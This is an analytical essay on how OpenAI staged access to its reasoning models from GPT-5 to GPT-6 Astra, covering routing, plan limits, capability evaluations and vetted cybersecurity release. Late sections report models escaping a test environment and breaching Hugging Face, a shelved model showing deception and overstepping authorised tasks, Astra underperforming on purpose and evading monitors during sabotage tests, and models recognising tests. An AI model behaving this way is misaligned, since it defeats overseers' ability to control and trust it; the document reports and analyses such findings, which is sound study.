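Business customers still have something close to the original arrangement. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, as it stood in November 2026, says that ChatGPT can add reasoning while Instant is selected, and that a setting called Higher intelligence controls this. In 2025, automatic reasoning did not count toward the limits on Thinking. For Business users, it can now count against their reasoning allowance even though the menu still shows Instant, so if the system reasons when it didn't need to, they can have fewer reasoned answers left for later.

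OpenAI kept some automatic choice on the consumer plans for other purposes. When it ended switching for Plus and Pro, it reserved the right to switch models for safety, as it had done with conversations about emotional distress. In April 2026 it introduced Fast answers. If someone asks a common factual question, such as which football team has won the most Super Bowls, and ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready, it can reply faster without consulting the user's past chats. OpenAI made this available on all plans and to signed-out visitors, and it is on unless the user turns it off. ChatGPT may therefore still decide that a free user's question needs less work than usual, but it generally leaves it to the user to ask for much more.

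### What people do with the choice

Before GPT-5, few people used reasoning when they had to select it themselves, even on the Plus plan. The default therefore determined how most people used ChatGPT, and when OpenAI changed it in December, the company could predict that most free users would keep the new default. Gizmodo thought OpenAI was counting on this.

There is also fair evidence that many people dislike waiting. In September 2025 OpenAI cited complaints about slow answers, and in January 2026 it cited a preference for faster ones. The TechRadar writer reported getting distracted after waiting more than ten seconds. Several OpenAI employees told The Information that most ChatGPT users no longer seemed to care whether the models got smarter. One said that in earlier years every big upgrade had brought a surge in use.

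Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI or its staff, and the company has not published the experiments behind its cuts to thinking time. Users notice a wait more readily than a wrong answer, so if OpenAI compares two settings by how many people come back the next day, the faster one has an advantage unrelated to accuracy. The faster setting may still be the better choice for most everyday requests, because reasoning would add little.

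Users can also dislike waiting without disliking reasoning. GPT-6 partly addresses this because it can start its answer while it is still thinking or using tools, then add what it finds without another prompt. A subscriber who has set the slider to High can begin reading before the reasoning is finished. A free user can press Think, but still has to recognise that the question is hard enough to need it.

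## Whether GPT-5 ended staged access to reasoning models

By the autumn of 2026, free users could send ChatGPT unlimited text messages and press Think for harder questions, but they got a weaker model than subscribers. OpenAI was therefore still staging access a year after GPT-5's launch. Whether the launch itself broke with that practice depends partly on what OpenAI wanted gradual release to achieve.

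### The case for iterative deployment

Altman gave OpenAI's reasons in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), an essay about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. He argued that a gradual transition would give the public, policymakers and institutions time to understand AI, experience its benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and introduce regulation. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI added that laboratory testing could not reveal every way people would use or abuse a system, so it planned to release new systems to steadily wider groups and improve them as it learned. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would change course significantly if the harms of releasing its models began to outweigh the benefits.

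OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) made a narrower argument for wide access. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at using them in real attacks. OpenAI therefore argued that wide access would help defenders repair their systems before attackers' tools caught up.

OpenAI can release models gradually by making each one only a little stronger than the last, or by giving each one to a small group before a large one. It can do either without the other, so GPT-5 can look like a break with the policy of gradual release or an example of it.

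People who had only used GPT-4o moved in one step to a system that included a full-size reasoning model. One could argue that OpenAI therefore abandoned gradual exposure, although nobody seems to have made that argument in print. Naito called for staged rollouts, but out of concern for users who lost a model they were attached to. Mollick welcomed the prospect of ordinary users encountering stronger AI.

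The opposite view is that GPT-5 completed a gradual rollout of reasoning models, because paying users had been able to use o3 since April 2025. Mowshowitz came closest to this view when he described GPT-5 as a large advance on GPT-4 that had arrived in stages, but he was judging the model rather than defending how OpenAI released it.

### How far GPT-5 moved beyond o3

If GPT-5 was another incremental step, gpt-5-thinking should have been only somewhat more capable than o3. Three outside organisations compared the two models, and OpenAI summarised their results in GPT-5's system card.

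METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, estimated how long a software task each model could handle. It compares a model's success rate with the time skilled people need for the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer. In a simplified version of that curve, the chance of success is

*p* = *h* ÷ (*h* + *t*)

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures how much human work a task represents, and the model itself may finish much faster.

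METR put the horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes for gpt-5-thinking and 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. On the simplified curve, gpt-5-thinking would complete 53% of two-hour tasks and o3 43%. On ten-minute tasks, the rates would be 93% and 90%, a difference few people would notice in daily use. METR's 95% confidence interval for gpt-5-thinking ran from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, which includes its estimate for o3. METR considered the new result consistent with the long-term trend.

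SecureBio, which works on biological threats, found the two models about equally capable in its field. The table shows average scores from ten runs of each test.

| SecureBio test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 42.0% | 41.4% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 58.3% | 53.7% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49.2% | 48.0% | 32.4% |
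| World Class Biology | 44.1% | 47.6% | Not given |

SecureBio also tested "helpful-only" versions of both models, which OpenAI prepares for evaluators so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. Their scores were also close. On a long task in designing DNA for virology, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.825 and o3 scored 0.830. On programming a laboratory robot, they scored 0.15 and 0.22 respectively. The version of gpt-5-thinking with safeguards refused every prompt in these longer tests.

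Both models beat the human experts on the written questions by a wide margin, so OpenAI had already reached this level with o3. GPT-5's launch made it available to people who had never paid for o3. Wider access can increase the risk of misuse even when the new model's answers are no better than its predecessor's, because more people can try to misuse it. OpenAI put stronger biological safeguards on gpt-5-thinking than it had on o3, which was a sensible response to the wider access.

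Pattern Labs, an AI security company, found more progress in computer hacking. It gave gpt-5-thinking 36 challenges, such as avoiding detection or breaking into a simulated network, with up to 50 turns for each. The model solved 17 of the 18 easy challenges, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It solved several that o3 had failed, but Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

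In OpenAI's own hacking tests, gpt-5-thinking performed roughly as well as o3. The small reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, did better than both in simulated networks. When testers gave it a rough plan, it became the first OpenAI model to complete a medium-difficulty attack on an online shop. OpenAI thought it did better because it worked at greater length. Free users could get this model after reaching their GPT-5 limit, so the smaller fallback was more capable than gpt-5-thinking in at least one respect that mattered for safety. OpenAI still judged the whole GPT-5 family to be below its High threshold for cybersecurity.

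These results support the view that GPT-5 continued a sequence, at least for abilities that could enable severe harm. The results come from OpenAI's summaries, but the evaluators' conclusions agree with the company's own tests in biology and differ only moderately in cybersecurity.

### How far the default moved

The change was larger for ordinary users. OpenAI tested how often its models failed to alert users in potentially urgent health conversations. gpt-5-thinking cut these errors more than fiftyfold from GPT-4o and more than eightfold from o3. The fast model, gpt-5-main, also made fewer of them than any earlier OpenAI model in the comparison. A free user describing chest pain could therefore expect a safer answer than before, whichever model the router chose. Health was also an exception to GPT-5's otherwise modest progress beyond o3.

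Elsewhere, how much changed for a user depended on the router. Someone whose messages all went to the fast model moved from one fast model to a better one. Some users did jump suddenly from GPT-4o to a full-size reasoning model, but on any one day they were a minority.

The earlier stage had also reached few people, since on a typical day hardly any Plus subscribers used the reasoning models they were paying for. OpenAI could learn from those months what keen subscribers did with o3, but it learned much less about how a teenager doing homework or an anxious patient would use a reasoning model that ChatGPT had selected for them. The public also learned little from o3, since most people had never tried it.

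OpenAI's best public model therefore improved fairly gradually in August 2025, but many more people suddenly had easy access to its abilities. The release was consistent with the part of iterative deployment that calls for small steps between models. It fits much less well with OpenAI's stated plan to release new systems to steadily wider groups, because access expanded from a few million committed users to nearly everyone in one step.

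### Which kinds of staging ended

Staged access can mean limits by date, plan, usage, model strength or vetted purpose. OpenAI changed these limits separately, as the table shows.

| Limit | August 2025: GPT-5 | December 2025: GPT-5.2 | 2026 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Almost gone for signed-in consumers, who waited days | Little sign of it on consumer plans | Returned for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 |
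| Plan | Mostly gone for the full-size reasoning model | Returned for automatic reasoning, which only paid plans kept | Strong: GPT-6 Astra for paid plans, Luna for Free and Go |
| Amount | Kept, with far lower limits on Free | Kept | Ended for ordinary text chats on Free and Go in August |
| Strength | Reduced, but GPT-5 Pro and smaller fallback models remained | Fast model by default on Free, with reasoning by hand | Wider than at GPT-5's launch, with separate Luna, Sol and Astra models |
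| Vetted purpose | Not required for GPT-5; a biology programme was in preparation | Not required for GPT-5.2 | Returned for first access to some models and for advanced cybersecurity work |

Access to reasoning models was most equal, by date and plan, in August 2025. Every signed-in user could use the same full-size reasoning model within days, although free users could select it only once a day. The claim that GPT-5 ended staged access is too strong because no limit disappeared completely, but OpenAI did briefly stop using the two limits that had most clearly separated paying users from everyone else.

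OpenAI returned to staggering access by date in spring 2026. It released GPT-5.5 to paying users in April and began giving everyone GPT-5.5 Instant, a separate, fast version, on 5 May. Free users who heard that GPT-5.5 had arrived on their plan were getting Instant, not the model released in April.

The gap was clearer with GPT-6. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September 2026, and free users began receiving a different model, GPT-6 Luna, five weeks later, on 8 October. OpenAI wrote in a forum post, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, that Astra was "rolling out in phases to everyone". But in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, it promised the model only to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users and to developers. OpenAI's release notes up to 30 October record no extension of Astra to the Free plan.

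OpenAI had also removed the limit on free users' text chats, but it sent all of those chats to Luna. Price probably explains much of that choice, as OpenAI reported one billion weekly users when it announced the change. It charged developers $6 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for GPT-6 Astra.

Safety is a poor explanation for the difference in access to Luna and Sol on the consumer plans. OpenAI rated both models High in biology and cybersecurity, and anyone who paid for Plus could use Sol without giving a reason. Charging for the stronger model limits how many people use it but does not screen out dangerous users.

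### Why vetted access returned

Vetting returned because of cybersecurity concerns, initially at the US government's request. In June 2026, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

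OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies, while OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. Approval would give officials a say in who could use a commercial product. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary, unlike the order that had forced its rival Anthropic to take models offline. A new executive order also directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access.

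In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent because it would keep the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. But it also gave its own reasons for a "phased release". Although GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the Critical threshold, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework, OpenAI warned that its tests could not cover every way people might combine the model with other tools. It also wanted to see whether the safeguards would interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI was therefore partly following a government request and partly using a limited release to learn, much as it had described iterative deployment in 2023.

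The restriction was brief for most of the GPT-5.6 family. About six weeks after the preview began, OpenAI announced that Luna would become the default for free users. All three GPT-5.6 models were rated High in cybersecurity, so that rating alone did not prevent public release. OpenAI planned to reserve the most sensitive biology and cybersecurity abilities for trusted defenders after the general release.

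On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the first Critical rating OpenAI had given.

A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a general goal. In OpenAI's tests without the normal safeguards, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running it. A year earlier, GPT-5 had solved none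 of Pattern Labs' four hard challenges.

OpenAI staged access to Astra in two ways. Selected organisations got the model early, and subscribers were to follow within days. Access for advanced cybersecurity work began with a much narrower group, which Fortune (2026) described as individuals and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its Daybreak cybersecurity programme, once it was confident that the model's restrictions were set correctly.

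The version for ordinary subscribers could review code for security problems and help repair them, but it would refuse to write an attack that proved a flaw was real. Security researchers often need such proof to persuade a software company to act. OpenAI accepted that the restrictions would hinder some legitimate work at first and planned to loosen them for approved defenders.

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was starting with businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities. A few days' lead is too short for that, since organisations can take weeks to test and install a patch. Any advantage defenders gained came mainly from the advanced abilities that OpenAI withheld from ordinary subscribers for longer.

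Vetting also deals with only one of the two dangers OpenAI identified. It can keep malicious people away from a model, but the model may still do things nobody authorised when a trustworthy person uses it. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) recounted that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by training Astra to stay within its instructions. It also added monitoring to all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

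That second danger delayed OpenAI's next model. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. Limiting the release to vetted users would have reduced the number of people affected, but not the model's deception.

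OpenAI continued with the smaller models, and began giving GPT-6.1 Sol to Pro users the day after Reuters reported that it had shelved the larger one. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) reports that the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. So by late 2026 OpenAI could hold a model back entirely, give it to vetted organisations, sell it to subscribers or put a smaller related model on the Free plan, though it had used only some of these options for GPT-5.

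### Whether wide access prepares people better

The best argument for wide default access is that people learn little from a technology they never use. Hardly any free users had pressed the reasoning button before GPT-5, so several months of optional access had done little to prepare the general public. The router gave reasoning to people who would not have looked for it.

But people can use a reasoning model without learning what it can do. At launch, ChatGPT did not show which model had answered, so free users could not easily connect a better answer with reasoning. Automatic reasoning also lasted only 18 weeks on the Free plan. No study seems to have compared how well people understood AI before and after GPT-5's release, or tested whether schools, employers and governments adapted faster than they would have with a slower release. OpenAI's claim that exposure prepares society is plausible,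 but GPT-5 provides little direct evidence for it.

OpenAI can learn things from a wide release that it cannot learn from a small, selected group. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model seriously harms one user in a million each week and OpenAI recognises every case.

| Release | Users | Expected cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| 20 companies with 1,000 users each | 20,000 | 0.02 |
| A random 1% of 700 million users | 7 million | 7 |
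| All 700 million users | 700 million | 700 |

The companies would probably see nothing for months, and their staff would differ from the public in age, health and reasons for using ChatGPT. Releasing the model to a random 1% of users would very probably reveal the problem in the first week. Releasing it to everyone would reveal the problem sooner but do a hundred times the harm. For a danger like this, a random trial is much better than either alternative, as long as the developer looks for the harm and can stop the trial.

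OpenAI's early A/B tests of GPT-5's fast model show that it could run trials on real users, although it reported only one result. It later developed a way to test a new model without exposing users to it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allowed this use of their data, had the new model rewrite the final reply in each, and counted how many replies broke OpenAI's rules. The simulation predicted that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and prohibited replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

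To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the result with the model's real behavior. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2, which is good for such rare events. The method can only test a new reply to an old conversation. It cannot show how users would respond to that reply, whether they would ask a stronger model different questions, or how they would feel about losing the old one. It would have helped find unsafe answers before GPT-5's launch, but would not have predicted the campaign to bring back GPT-4o.

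The method also depends on earlier wide releases to supply the conversations. This gives some support to OpenAI's policy, since experience from one model's public use can make the next release safer. But the method also weakens the argument that a company must give a new model to everyone to learn how it will behave.

In cybersecurity, the people who maintain software and networks most need time to prepare. Gradual access can give them a head start if it includes enough of them. Limiting access to twenty companies could exclude the volunteers who maintain widely used free software and the small hospitals that depend on it, which is a good reason to share OpenAI's concern about permanent government control of access. Giving access to a larger group of vetted defenders would address that concern better than giving every subscriber a tool for building attacks, which the concern does not justify.

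Wide access after a short random trial seems the better policy for everyday uses, because most of the benefits and many of the faults appear only among ordinary users. If a few malicious people could use an ability to cause great damage, gradual access is better, because the harm from one person's misuse could outweigh what the company learns from millions of harmless conversations. OpenAI follows this division by separating Astra's general abilities from its advanced hacking abilities, provided that Astra's refusals work. In tests that deliberately tried to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring and account checks would have to catch the other 8.5%.

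### What a safe release of GPT-5 says about stronger models

No catastrophe followed GPT-5's release, and none of the outside evaluators had expected one. METR had concluded that gpt-5-thinking was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to seriously mislead them about its abilities or sabotage their work, or to copy itself and survive outside its developers' control. It believed these conclusions held "with some margin", meaning that they would still hold after further progress no greater than the step from o3 to gpt-5-thinking.

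That step lengthened the time horizon by half. Another 50% increase would take it from 2 hours 15 minutes to about 3 hours 20 minutes. METR did not express its margin this way, and a single number cannot capture all the risks it considered. But the calculation shows that the verdict covered only a little progress beyond GPT-5, so a model several steps ahead needs a new assessment even if each step was small.

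A gradual series of releases can hide this problem, because each release looks reasonable when the model is only slightly stronger than one that caused no disaster, but the series can still cross a threshold. OpenAI rated gpt-5-thinking below High in cybersecurity in August 2025, treated a model as High for the first time in February 2026 and rated Astra as Critical in September. Experience with GPT-5 could not show that Astra was safe, because GPT-5 lacked the capabilities that made Astra dangerous.

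OpenAI's lessons about safeguards carry over better. It reported strengthening its cybersecurity protections with each launch after February, and it kept adding to a collection of known attacks to test on later models. But safeguards can also become less effective. OpenAI found GPT-5 Thinking's chain of thought easier to monitor than o3's, but Astra's harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests and sometimes complete sabotage tasks without being detected. OpenAI saw less of this problem on complex tasks, where Astra still needed to write out its reasoning.

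Tests become harder to trust as models learn to recognise them, and GPT-5 already showed signs of this. In one METR exercise, gpt-5-thinking correctly named the test it was taking. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, found deceptive actions in about 4% of its test runs with gpt-5-thinking and 8% with o3. It also found that gpt-5-thinking often reasoned about the purpose of a test, which made it harder to know whether the model would behave as well outside tests.

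OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit with Astra. In a test based on the Hugging Face breach, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems rather than do its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, had done so in 48% of cases. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the test related to Astra's training, and warned that finding no failures did not prove the model reliable in every setting.

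Staged public access also starts too late to address some dangers. METR pointed out in 2025 that if it had found serious risks in gpt-5-thinking, the best time to act would already have passed, because those risks also applied to OpenAI's internal use of the model and to its theft. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, which comes before any staged release to subscribers. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach.
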